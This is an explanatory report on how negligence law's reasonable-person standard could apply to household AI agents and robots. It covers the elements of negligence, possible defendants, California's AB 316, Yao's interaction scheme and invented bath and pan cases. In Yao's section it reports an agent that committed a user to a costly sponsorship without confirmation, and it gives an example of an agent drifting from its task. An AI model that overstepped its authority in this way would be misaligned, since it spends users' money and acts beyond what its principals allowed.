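# A reasonable person standard of care for household AI agents

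## Household agents and the law of negligence

A household agent is an AI system that acts in a home with some independence. Some are robots with arms and hands, and others are software that controls appliances, locks or heating. Both kinds will encounter and sometimes create hazards, meaning conditions in the home that can injure someone or damage property.

Under the law of negligence, a person who injures somebody by failing to take reasonable care must compensate them. To decide whether someone took reasonable care, a court compares what they did with what a "reasonable person", an imagined careful person, would have done in the same circumstances. The level of care a reasonable person would take is called the standard of care. Courts developed this test for humans, largely through ordinary accidents such as a slip on a wet floor or a fire that spreads next door. Household agents are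 now starting to do the chores in which such accidents happen.

### From fixed programs to vague commands

Most machines in a home still follow fixed programs. A washing machine runs the cycle its owner picks, and a thermostat holds the temperature someone set. Newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and words into movements. Ingold (2026) writes in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* that these models let a robot respond to vague instructions and act in situations its programmers never anticipated. In a press release, the robotics company 1X similarly claims that the model in its humanoid robot, NEO, generates its own actions amid clutter and changing light, though this claim should be discounted somewhat because 1X sells the robot.

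Even if the change is smaller than reported, it matters for liability because it moves a judgment from the owner to the machine. A thermostat has no setting for "cosy", so the owner has to choose a temperature, and any mistake in that choice is the owner's. With a model controlling the thermostat, the owner can ask for "cosy" and the software sets the temperature.

NEO is a fair example of what a home robot offers at the end of 2026. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, it costs $20,000 and will open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights from its first day in a home. The owner can book a 1X employee to guide it remotely through chores it does not know. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reports that 1X planned to deliver the first units to private customers by the end of the year, and in early November *Your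 Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still called the robot "upcoming". Koetsier describes a video from 1X's chief designer in which a NEO head with no body takes a spoken request for a film and starts one on the television. The designer's colleagues were already connecting such heads to their whole houses. A home robot and home-control software are therefore less distinct than they look, and the same model may run both.

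Other companies have also put robots in homes, in small numbers. Ingold reports that Figure AI placed its Figure 03 humanoid in homes for early testing in late 2025, and that the robot has foam-padded limbs and fingertip sensors that register a force of three grams. In San Francisco, Tau Robotics rents out humanoids that vacuum, wipe kitchen counters and take out the trash for $30 an hour, in a pilot open to 1,000 households, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. Low-end prices are falling. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, sells its R1 for $4,900. Ghoshal (2026), in *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700*, describes the $1,688 Nori A3, which its maker planned to assemble in a batch of just 100 that autumn.

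### How common they are

Simple home robots are already common. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted almost 34.2 million consumer robots sold in 2025, most of them domestic, in a release carried by LiveNews.co.nz, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). IDC separately counted 32.72 million cleaning robots shipped that year, including vacuums, lawn mowers and window cleaners, in *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026). A robot vacuum can trip someone and a robot mower can cause a worse injury, but neither does tasks such as running a bath or working beside a stove.

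Humanoids are much rarer, and estimates of their shipments vary. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000 units, while TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100. The federation's figure for all of 2025 is about 7,000, less than half of what Counterpoint's growth rate implies for that year. Part of the gap is probably because the federation counts only humanoids taller than 140 cm, while Counterpoint notes strong demand for small ones.

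Forecasts for all of 2026 are just over 50,000 (Counterpoint), 60,000 (TechNode) and roughly 82,000 (cited in *What “Safe Robot” Means* by Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026). The lowest now looks the most likely. Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months, including about 16,000 in the third quarter, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Reaching 82,000 would take another 44,000 in three months.

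Very few of these machines are in homes. Counterpoint's breakdown by use for the first half of the year has no category for homes. Entertainment, research and data collection together made up more than 60% of shipments, service and guidance about 19%, factories 13% and warehouses 5%. That leaves at most 3%, or about 660 robots, for all other uses, though the named categories may include a few robots in homes. None of these counts includes agents that are only software.

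### Errors and a kick

Rachman and colleagues give a piece of arithmetic that shows why small error rates matter. Suppose a robot acts as intended 99% of the time, which would be a technical feat, and makes 10,000 movements a day. Then

$$10{,}000 \times (1 - 0.99) = 100$$

movements a day go wrong. Raise the rate to 99.99% and the robot still errs once a day, in every home that has one. Most of those errors will be a dropped sock. The sum counts departures from the intended movement, though, and a robot can also do harm while moving exactly as intended. No reliability figure of this kind would pick that up.

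An accident in June 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell even what kind of failure occurred. A Unitree G1 humanoid was performing martial arts for a crowd at an amusement park in Xinjiang, in north-west China, when a kindergarten boy leaned in close and its spinning kick hit him in the abdomen. He doubled over in pain but reportedly escaped serious injury. Lim (2026) described the accident in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, an Asia Business Daily article that drew on the news agency Yonhap. Lim adds that robots like the G1 run programmed moves well but are poor at noticing and avoiding sudden changes around them, and that another G1 had hurt a child in March by swinging its arm during a dance.

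The video spread quickly, and the reports differ. Ulanoff (2026) writes in *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it* that the kick landed on the chest. The parents complained that staff were controlling the robot and that it was not autonomous at all, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) from RT en Español, a Russian state outlet. Both versions could be true, since an operator may start a routine that the robot then carries out blindly. A show in a park is weak evidence about how a laundry robot would behave in a kitchen, but this one provides a real injury to which the law can be applied.

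### The four elements of negligence

An injured person who sues for negligence (the claimant) has to prove four things against the defendant. Each American state has its own version of the law, but the outline is much the same in every state and in England, where most of the law began.

1. **Duty.** The defendant owed the claimant a duty to take care. This is usually easy to show when the defendant's own activity put people at risk of physical injury. It is much harder when the defendant merely failed to help. American and English courts recognise no general duty to rescue a stranger, although a parent has to protect a child, and someone who has taken charge of a helpless person has to look after that person.
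2. **Breach.** The defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care. As Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, put it, a defendant need not take extraordinary care, and minimal care will not do either.
3. **Causation.** The breach brought about the harm. Courts generally ask first whether the harm would have happened anyway, and then whether it was the kind of harm that made the conduct careless to begin with.
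4. **Damage.** The claimant suffered actual harm. A near miss supports no claim in negligence, however reckless the conduct behind it.

Suppose the kick had happened at a park in Ohio. The company running the show would owe its spectators a duty, because its own performance endangered them. Causation would be easy to prove, and a painful blow to the stomach counts as damage even if it heals in a day. The dispute would be about breach. A jury would consider how far back the staff kept the crowd, whether anyone stood ready to stop the robot, and whether the staff knew about the dance in March, and then decide whether a careful operator would have done more.

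Negligence law has never required perfect safety of anyone, so a jury would not require it of a household robot. Some accidents happen even though everyone took proper care, and negligence law leaves those injuries without compensation. Ulanoff's headline calls for a stricter standard, keeping robots away from people until they are "100% safe", and many parents would agree.

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that anyone was careless. The claimant must still prove the harm and its cause, but the defendant cannot escape liability by showing that they took every reasonable precaution.

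A person injured by a defective household agent may have a claim of that kind against the manufacturer, meaning the company that sells the finished agent under its name. However, some tests for a defect still involve questions of reasonable care.

### The reasonable person

The standard of care is objective: it does not depend on what the defendant thought, intended or was capable of. The classic case is the English decision *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837). Menlove had stacked his hay near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him for weeks that the stack might catch fire, but he said he would chance it. The stack caught fire and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, and should not suffer for lacking the highest intelligence. The court refused to measure care by each person's own judgment, because the standard would then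 vary from person to person. It asked instead what a man of ordinary prudence would have done.

Another English case, *Blyth v Birmingham Waterworks* of 1856, supplied the definition lawyers still repeat. Baron Alderson said that negligence is doing something a prudent and reasonable person would not do, or failing to do something a reasonable person would do. An exceptional frost had damaged the company's pipes, and water had flooded Blyth's house. The company won because it had prepared for ordinary frosts and nobody could reasonably expect it to have prepared for that one.

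The test takes some circumstances into account. Courts compare a child with other children of the same age, and a blind person with a careful person who is blind, but they make no allowance for clumsiness or bad judgment. Patel and colleagues cite scholars who doubt the test's neutrality, arguing that an apparently objective standard can favour one group's idea of normal behaviour over another's.

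An objective test is attractive for household agents because it depends only on outward conduct. Nobody knows how to establish what an agent meant to do, or whether it can mean to do anything. Menlove's state of mind made no difference, so in principle a court could judge an agent's conduct by the same standard without settling whether the agent has a mind. The agent could not be the defendant, so some person or company would have to answer for its conduct.

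### Rules and standards

Reasonable care is also an open standard rather than a rule. Patel and colleagues explain the difference with a spill on a grocery store's floor. A rule would require the store to clean it up within three minutes, just as a speed limit sets a maximum of 45 miles per hour. The law instead requires reasonable care under the circumstances, which may differ between a quiet morning and a crowded afternoon, or from one store to another. Someone has to judge what is reasonable, often only after a customer has slipped.

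Judges have tried to turn the standard into fixed rules, without much success. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v Goodman* (1927), the US Supreme Court considered the case of a driver killed by a train at a crossing. Justice Holmes wrote that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure that no train is dangerously near must stop and get out of the vehicle to look. The rule was clear, but seven years later the same court narrowed it in *Pokora v Wabash Railway*, where boxcars had blocked a truck driver's view. Justice Cardozo pointed out that getting out to look would have been little use, since a train could arrive while the driver walked back to his truck, and that at some crossings it would be dangerous. The court sent the question of care back to the jury.

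A rule such as "never fill a bath above a set temperature" can be written in one line of code and tested in a minute. "Take reasonable care with hot water" is harder to code and test, but it covers situations that nobody listed in advance, which are common in a home. Very few binding rules exist for household agents so far. In March 2026 Ingold found that the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the main US regulator of household products, had not finalised any mandatory standard for AI-enabled consumer robots. That leaves voluntary engineering specifications such as ISO 13482 for personal-care robots. When one of these machines hurts someone, much will therefore depend on the general standard of reasonable care.

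### Two invented cases

Both of the following cases are invented, but the wording of the first instruction comes from Rachman and colleagues, who imagine a robot hearing it in a care home in 2036.

**The bath case.** Someone asks a household agent to run a "nice and toasty" bath for an older resident but doesn't specify a temperature. Every tap and valve works as designed, but the agent makes the water too hot, and it scalds the resident.

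In the pan case, an owner leaves oil heating on the stove and walks out of the kitchen while a toddler is nearby. A household robot passes the pan on its way to fetch the laundry. It does nothing about the pan and fetches the laundry without a mistake, and the oil burns the child.

Judged only by their movements, both agents performed perfectly. In the bath case, the agent created the hazard while following an instruction that a person would also have had to interpret. In the pan case, the owner created the hazard, and nobody had asked the robot to watch the stove or the child. A careful human helper would probably have tested the water with a hand, and would have been very unlikely to walk past the pan. Could negligence law be used to determine what each agent should have done?

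## Who answers for what a household agent does

Nobody can sue a household agent. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that an AI system is property under current law, with no rights or duties and therefore no liability of its own. It also has no money. If a court found only that a robot had acted unreasonably in running a scalding bath, the injured resident would collect nothing. A "reasonable agent" test is useful only if it helps a court decide whether some person or company must pay.

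In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could buy a full-price ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", but the tribunal ordered the airline to pay the passenger $812.02. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for California's senators, describes the case and reports that no defendant had yet won with such an argument.

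California does not let defendants argue that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule comes from AB 316, which the governor signed in October 2025 and which became section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code at the start of 2026. It covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so it binds an owner as much as a manufacturer. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). But it creates no new liability, so an injured person still has to prove that somebody was careless or that the product was defective.

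Business groups objected that a court might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. A late amendment lets defendants present evidence about causation, what they could have foreseen and other people's fault. A manufacturer still cannot argue that the robot acted by itself, but it can make the similar argument that nobody could have predicted what the robot would do. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) gives a reason to expect this second argument to fail in most cases: the defendant needs to have foreseen only the general kind of harm. For example, scalding is a foreseeable result of letting a machine run baths, even if the events that led to it were unusual.

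### The possible defendants

Up to five parties may have had some control over the agent before it hurt someone.

| Party | What it controls | How it could be careless |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Sensors, built-in limits, instructions, updates | Leaving out a water temperature check; ignoring reports of accidents in other homes |
| Model developer | Training data, tests of the model, information for manufacturers | Releasing a model that it knows misreads vague requests |
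| Owner | The agent's tasks and surroundings | Assigning a task that the manual rules out; ignoring earlier mistakes |
| Remote human operator | The agent's movements while connected | Carrying on with a blocked camera |
| Rental firm | Maintenance, choice of machine, staff | Sending out a damaged robot or an untrained operator |

The manufacturer will usually be the main target. It puts the whole machine together, and it can learn from accidents in thousands of homes.

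An essay in Lawfare points out that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so having no contract with anybody in the house does not protect the model developer. Choi accepts that the developer has a stronger defence if the robot's manufacturer retrained the model and the model's behaviour changed substantially. Manufacturers will often retrain, because a general model has to learn to use a particular robot's arms and cameras.

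*Embodied AI* (2025) raises the question of whether a robot's original manufacturer is still responsible for it when a new model runs on the old hardware. Courts can use negligence law to address this by asking who decided to combine the two and what they tested first. A manufacturer that sent out the new model as an update is much more likely to be liable than one whose customer installed a hobbyist's model. For self-driving cars, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act settles much of this in advance by designating a responsible entity. *Embodied AI* recommends the same approach for robots.

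A remote operator is the most familiar kind of defendant. If a 1X employee steers a NEO robot into someone, a court can ask what a careful operator would have done with the same camera view and the same delay. The employer would normally pay the damages.

Owners are harder to judge. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, starts from the premise that a person can breach a duty of care only if some level of care would have prevented the harm. The paper mainly concerns software that advises people, such as a diagnostic tool that finds patterns no doctor can see. A doctor often cannot tell at the time whether the tool's answer is wrong, so taking more care does not help. Some errors are then statistically certain to happen without any user being at fault, and injured patients regularly lose their cases. People also have limited attention for supervising machines.

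AI that copies human abilities is easier to check. Selbst notes that when a self-driving car hits something, anyone watching can see the error. Most household chores are similar, since anybody can test the temperature of a bath by hand. But people buy a robot so that they don't have to check, and after it has run 200 good baths, hardly anyone will. A jury would have to decide how often a reasonable owner checks, with little common experience to draw on. Selbst would still not free users of all liability, because they could then escape their duties of care by buying a more advanced computer.

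### An injury in a shopping mall

When a rented humanoid robot injured a boy in China, the rental company paid all of his medical and nutrition costs, according to *机器人租赁纠纷频发，责任如何认定* (2026), a report on robot rental disputes in the Chinese newspaper Legal Daily. The robot was one of four performing on a stage in a mall in Linyi in March 2026. Staff had put up a cordon and repeatedly told people to keep back, but children climbed over it to touch the robots. The robot's leg struck the boy during a martial arts sequence. Liu Xiaocheng, whose company had rented out the robots, said the machine could not break off a routine in time once it had received the command.

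The payment shows little about who is legally liable. Liu said rental firms mostly pay the whole bill to avoid a dispute and keep the client, and that his own contracts rarely deal with accidents. Zhang Li, a law professor interviewed by Legal Daily, would hold the rental firm mainly responsible if its operator made a mistake. A firm that sends staff along supplies a service as well as a machine, and article 1191 of China's Civil Code makes employers liable for harm their staff cause at work. Zhang would hold the organiser mainly responsible for an uneven floor or missing barriers, and the manufacturer responsible for a design defect or inadequate warnings.

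In Linyi the barrier was up, and the newspaper reports no operating error. The remaining possible faults are the robot's inability to stop quickly, which is a matter for the manufacturer, and the decision to have it perform kicks near children anyway, which is a matter for the rental firm and the organiser. On those facts, the rental firm may well have paid for more than its own fault.

### The machine's conduct and the builders' work

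After an accident, a court could examine what the agent did in the home or how carefully people designed and tested it. Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, would call an algorithm negligent if it causes injuries more often than a benchmark rate. Choi would instead ask whether the builders took enough care in designing, testing, deploying and maintaining the system.

An agent can act reasonably even when the company that made it was careless. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) imagines a model that tells a user a poisonous mushroom is edible because its developer connected it to an unreliable database. The model may have acted reasonably on the information it had, while the developer was careless in supplying it. Similarly, a household agent might check a bath and get a reading of 38°C when the water is actually 50°C, because the manufacturer never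 calibrated the sensor. A sensible helper might well have trusted the reading.

Conversely, a robot can act unreasonably even though its manufacturer took reasonable care. A manufacturer may test thoroughly, take more precautions than its competitors, and still sell a robot that once in a million baths does something no careful person would do.

Ramakrishnan concludes that the developer's care should decide the case. This is the better view for negligence law, which is meant to judge the conduct of the people who pay damages. But it is hard on claimants, because a resident burned by a robot knows what it did and nothing about how anyone tested it. The robot's conduct should therefore count as evidence of whether its builders took care. Ramakrishnan would let a claimant reach the jury without further proof of breach when a model clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance.

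Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, considers whether courts should treat AI modelers, the people who choose a model's data and training settings, as professionals like doctors. Under the customary care standard that applies to doctors, a jury asks whether the doctor departed from the profession's accepted practice, but it may not ask whether that practice is itself reasonable. Choi thinks this standard suits an occupation only when its science is uncertain enough to require personal judgement, bad outcomes are unavoidable, and society needs the service anyway.

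AI modelers cannot avoid all bad outcomes. Choi doubts that they meet the other conditions, because they mostly choose among a narrow set of methods that have worked before, and AI services had not become essential when he wrote. He recommends strict liability in the short term. Later, courts could apply customary care where experts cannot agree and ordinary reasonable care where they can. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, also from 2024, Choi is more favorable to customary care because practices are changing so quickly.

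Customary care looks like a poor standard for household robots, which people need less than patients need surgeons. Humanoid makers have barely begun selling to private homes, so a jury that could not question their customs would have to accept whatever the first few companies happened to do.

### Employees, contractors, animals and children

The law sometimes makes one party pay for what another did, and scholars have tried several of those rules on AI.

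**Employees.** An employer pays for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a robot counted as its owner's employee and negligently scalded someone, the owner would pay despite having had no part in training it. Treating the robot as the manufacturer's employee would make the manufacturer pay, which is better, but the analogy fits badly after a sale. Ramakrishnan compares a model that has left its developer's control to a young person who gets job training from a charity, which is not liable for what he does while working for someone else. The employee analogy better fits a rented robot that the manufacturer still updates and supervises.

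**Independent contractors.** A client is generally not liable for a contractor's negligence, because the contractor decides how to do the work. If a plumber negligently floods the flat below, this rule protects the homeowner, and the neighbour can still sue the plumber. If a robot caused the flood instead, the same rule would protect the owner but leave open whom the neighbour could sue.

**Animals.** At common law, the keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable for injuries it causes. A dog's keeper is strictly liable only after learning that the particular dog is dangerous, although many American states now have stricter statutes. This knowledge requirement carries over well to robots, but unlike dogs, robots running the same software share their habits. If one robot scalds someone, the manufacturer is therefore on notice about every robot of that type, though owners elsewhere may not have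 heard about the injury.

At common law, parents pay for harm caused by their own carelessness, such as leaving matches with a child known to start fires, but not automatically for harm caused by the child's carelessness. Some statutes make them pay for the child's carelessness in limited cases. The common-law rule is about right for robot owners, since it requires only sensible supervision. But it doesn't cover the company that trained the robot, which is why Choi objects to comparisons with children and wild animals.

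### Yao's scheme

*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) explains the appeal of borrowed rules. Courts can usually allocate responsibility when the user had close control or the manufacturer could clearly foresee the harm, but autonomous agents reduce both control and foreseeability. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) calls the result a "responsibility gap". In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) thinks such worries are exaggerated and argues that existing law needs only targeted refinements.

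In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) also uses existing law, choosing among its doctrines based on how the person and the agent were working together. Yao distinguishes pure tool use, joint planning (which has two forms) and autonomous drift. The household examples in this table are invented.

| Interaction | Household example | Doctrine | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use: the person controls each step | The owner sets an exact temperature and the valve overshoots | Ordinary law on product defects and warnings | The manufacturer, if the product is defective |
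| Joint planning: the agent pursues the person's goal | "Run a nice and toasty bath" | The control test for independent contractors | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the means |
| Joint planning: the person follows the agent's advice | An app says a pan is safe to leave, and the owner leaves it | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The developer if the app hid its uncertainty; the person if they ignored clear warnings |
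| Autonomous drift: the agent leaves the plan | A robot on a laundry errand starts sorting the medicine cabinet | Frolic and detour, then strict product liability | The developer |

"Developer" here means the company that built the agent, which in a home will often be the manufacturer. "Frolic and detour" comes from employment cases. An employer is still liable for harm a delivery driver causes on a small detour, but not for harm the driver causes after abandoning the job for his own purposes, which is a frolic.

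To sort a case, Yao asks four questions about the specific harmful step. The interaction log should answer each of them.

1. Had a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
3. Did the step fall within the agent's declared abilities and permissions?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without asking for confirmation? Such a step is irreversible, affects third parties, has legal consequences or lies outside the user's ordinary environment.

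When an agent takes a step the person did not authorise, the step counts as joint planning if it still serves the person's goal, and as drift if it does not or if it serves a new goal the person never considered. The agent has a duty to ask for confirmation when the risk is high, but the level of risk does not determine whether the step is joint planning or drift.

In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos. It agreed overnight to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The sponsorship was a means to his goal, so this was joint planning. Yao assigns responsibility mainly to the companies that let the agent make such a commitment without a spending cap or a confirmation step.

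The scheme is less convincing inside a house. The control test depends largely on the *right* to control how someone works, even if the client never uses it. A person who hires a roofer has little such right. An owner standing in the bathroom can watch the robot, tell it which tap to turn and switch it off. The robot therefore resembles an employed housekeeper more than a contractor under that test, and the owner would pay, the opposite of Yao's result. Yao could reply that the right means little when the owner is asleep or cannot tell what the model will do next. That reply is persuasive for only some accidents, so the answer should depend partly on who was present.

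The frolic analogy is also weak because an employee on a frolic has purposes of his own and the victim can sue him, whereas a drifting agent has only malfunctioned. The doctrine gives a reason to excuse the user, but the manufacturer's liability comes independently from product law.

The four questions also assume there was a harmful step, but the robot in the pan case took none. It fetched the laundry as asked and within its permissions, and the problem was what it failed to do.

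Yao acknowledges that the scheme rests mainly on US law and that nobody has tested it against court decisions. The safeguards Yao proposes, such as confirmation before risky actions, could be worth having even if courts reject the categories.

### Dividing the loss

Several parties may be at fault, including the injured person. Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each a percentage of the fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) illustrate the rule in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* with an injury worth $100,000, for which a victim who is 1% at fault recovers $99,000. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, which a few American states keep, the same victim recovers nothing. Many other states bar the claim only when the victim's share reaches 50% or 51%.

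How much the victim can then collect depends on the liability rule. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from any defendant who is partly at fault. The difference matters when robots come from small start-ups. Suppose a robot scalds a resident, causing $100,000 in damages, and a jury assigns 70% of the fault to a start-up that has since gone bankrupt with nothing left and 30% to the model developer. The resident gets $30,000 under several liability and $100,000 under joint and several liability.

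An AI agent cannot be held liable, but jurors may still want to blame it. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in accidents involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping and a loss of data. The participants first divided fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the AI's user and the AI itself, and 36% blamed the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, depending on the method of counting, they moved some of that blame to the victim or the user.

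None of the accidents involved a robot, and a burned resident might get more sympathy than the victim of a phone scam. Still, the experiment suggests that when someone is hurt at home, jurors who cannot blame the robot may decide that the family should have known better than to trust it. To protect victims' compensation, the researchers suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care.

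### Responsibility for the bath and the pan

In the bath case, most of the responsibility should fall on the manufacturer. It sold a machine that runs baths, it could foresee vague requests and frail bathers, and it decided whether the machine would check the water or limit its heat. Yao's questions support the same conclusion: the hot water served the user's goal, and a scald can do irreversible harm to someone else. The model developer should share the loss if it knew that its model misjudged such requests and didn't disclose it. If a remote operator was running the bath, the operator's employer should pay for any carelessness, and a rental firm should pay if it skipped maintenance that would have prevented the scald.

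The person who asked for the bath relied on the agent as they would on a competent helper. Their share of the responsibility should be small or nothing, unless the agent had overheated a bath before or they had clear instructions to test the water. The resident should bear none of it. Herbosch notes that victims differ greatly in how much control they have over an AI system, and a frail person may have had no say in whether a robot ran the bath.

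In the pan case, the owner bears most of the responsibility. Leaving hot oil unattended near a toddler is careless whether or not there is a robot in the house. The owner would have a partial excuse if the manufacturer had encouraged people to rely on the robot, for instance by advertising that it watches the kitchen.

The toddler is too young to be at fault but may still receive less compensation. If the owner is a parent, the family will probably prefer to sue the manufacturer. Under several liability, each percentage point of fault the jury assigns to the parent reduces what the child can collect from the manufacturer. AB 316 still lets the manufacturer argue that the parent was to blame.

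The manufacturer should pay a share of the damages only if it had a duty to make a laundry robot respond to dangers the robot happens to pass. Without that duty, it should pay nothing, even if the robot's cameras could easily have detected the danger.

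## What reasonable care requires when an agent meets a hazard

A robot might carry laundry past a pan of hot oil without responding to the danger for several reasons. Its camera may never have pointed at the stove. The camera may have picked up the pan, but the software failed to identify hot oil as a burn risk to children. Or the software may have rated the danger correctly, but the robot continued with the laundry because nobody had designed it to do anything else. A parent would see the same failure in each case, but a manufacturer would have to fix each one differently, and a court would look for different evidence.

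### Six steps

Handling a hazard takes six steps, and carelessness is possible at every one. The failures in this table are invented.

| Step | A failure in the bath case | A failure in the pan case |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Nothing measures the water | The camera faces the floor while the robot travels |
| Recognise | The software classes 55°C as "toasty" | The software labels the pan but not the danger |
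| Estimate | It leaves out the bather's age | It assumes that no child lives there |
| Choose | The agent keeps filling | The robot continues to the laundry |
| Act | It adds cold water without mixing it in | It gives a warning in an empty room |
| Check | It takes no second reading | It leaves before anyone comes |

At the fourth step the agent can continue, stop, warn someone, intervene or call for help. Stopping can be dangerous in a home. For example, if a robot stops while filling a bath, the hot tap may keep running. Stopping can also limit what a robot can do. Hubbard (2014), in *Sophisticated Robots*, objects that designers made dangerous robots much less useful when, for safety, they put them behind barriers or made them halt when a person came close.

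Intervening has its own risks. Switching off the burner under a pan of hot oil makes a fire less likely, but the oil can still burn someone for a good while, and a robot that tries to move the pan may spill it. The careful choice is probably to call the owner loudly and wait near the stove until somebody comes.

Failing to look can be negligent in itself. Hubbard cites *Brouse v United States* (1949), in which a federal court in Ohio found the operator of a plane on autopilot negligent for not keeping a constant lookout for other aircraft. A household robot usually has no human watching, so its manufacturer has to design it to watch for hazards itself.

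### Hazards the agent creates and hazards it finds

These requirements matter in court only if somebody had a duty to deal with the hazard. *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty* (Abraham and Kendrick, 2019) explains the traditional rule with a pedestrian who steps into the road. The driver of an approaching car must take reasonable care to avoid a collision, but a bystander watching from the corner has no duty to act. In a harsher, well-known textbook example, an expert swimmer with a boat and a rope may legally sit on the dock, smoke a cigarette and watch a stranger drown.

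Someone who creates a danger has a duty to protect others from it, even if they created it without fault. If a car stalls in the middle of the road, its driver must take care to protect oncoming traffic, whatever caused the stall. In the bath case, the agent is in the driver's position because it ran the hot water. Even if a faulty water heater made the bath too hot, the manufacturer still needs to have given the agent some way to respond.

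The pan case resembles the bystander's, but the distinction between creating a risk and failing to prevent harm is not firm. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, courts should consider whether a defendant's "entire conduct" created a risk. Failing to brake is an omission, for example, but it is part of driving the car, which created the danger. The Restatement treats a failure to warn about a hidden danger in a product the same way, since selling the product created the risk. The burned child's lawyer could argue that selling a household robot also created a risk. The manufacturer would answer that the robot did not create the danger, because the oil was just as hot before it came in.

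*The Restatement's Risk Architecture* (2009), which discusses a draft of that text, warns that a judge might read "created a risk" to cover any conduct that was a factual cause of the harm. On that reading, the manufacturer could owe a duty if the owner would have stayed in the kitchen without a robot in the house.

Abraham and Kendrick think the whole distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it fails. One of their examples is a landlord whose weak locks let an attacker into the building. Courts used to say that such a landlord had done nothing and so owed no duty. Since the 1970s they have generally recognised a duty, but some call it ordinary care and others call it an exception to the rule that bystanders need not help. Household robots will produce cases that are just as hard to classify. Suppose a robot moves a chair to vacuum and leaves it beside the stove, or opens a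 safety gate and does not close it, and a toddler then reaches a pan of hot oil. Even though the robot did not heat the oil, courts should treat the chair and the open gate as hazards it helped to create.

The bystander rule may also be wrong for machines. One of its main justifications is that forcing people to help strangers would limit their personal freedom, and a robot has no such freedom to protect. But a robot that looks for every hazard in a home would cost its manufacturer more, because it needs more sensors and testing, and it would also watch the family all day.

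A narrower duty would require the agent only to warn about grave dangers it has already recognised. This would be new law, and a manufacturer could escape the duty by building an agent that recognises fewer dangers.

### Who promised to watch

The exception to the bystander rule most likely to apply to a household agent is the undertaking. Anyone who promises or begins a protective service must take reasonable care over it if people rely on it or if doing it badly would leave them worse off. Abraham and Kendrick give the example of a school that supplies crossing guards and then fails to send them.

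The injured person does not have to be the one who received the promise. An older version of the Restatement, quoted in the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Bjerke v. Johnson*, covers services that the provider should recognise as necessary to protect a third person. A toddler could therefore rely on a company's promise to a parent.

Companies sell home robots that monitor for signs of trouble. According to AARP's *Can a Robot Be a Good Companion for Your Older Loved One?*, Amazon's Astro robot can patrol a house and go to a door or window when it detects breaking glass or a smoke alarm. Samsung (2026) promotes a "Safety Patrol" feature for a robot vacuum. If an older relative shows no activity for a set period, a caregiver gets a notification and can send the vacuum to look around with its camera and check, for example, whether someone is incapacitated.

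The vacuum cannot undertake anything, so a court would look at what Samsung said and what the family did in response. Samsung's description supports a fairly narrow undertaking to send the notification and make the patrol work. The family would have a plausible claim if a bug stopped the notification and a relative lay on the floor all night, but almost no claim if the vacuum rolled past a pan of hot oil, because Samsung made no promise about that hazard. Vague slogans such as "your home's guardian" are harder to assess, and a court may dismiss them as sales talk.

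People can come to rely on a household agent even when nobody promised them much. *機器人陪長輩，家人少做什麼？* (yam News, 2026) retells an Associated Press story about Brian and Brenda Marquis, a couple in the United States. Brian has a brain injury and dementia, and a University of New Hampshire laboratory operates a Stretch 4 robot in their home that reminds him to drink, eat lunch and exercise. Brenda used to be afraid to leave him alone for long and had groceries delivered, but now she goes shopping herself. The robot follows a written care routine, and the article stresses that it cannot take over judging danger or handling emergencies. If Brian fell while Brenda was out, whether reasonable care had been taken would depend in large part on what the laboratory had told her about those limits.

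An owner can also give an undertaking. If a daughter tells her father that the robot will watch over him, and then stops visiting, she has arguably taken on the job of making sure the robot watches him.

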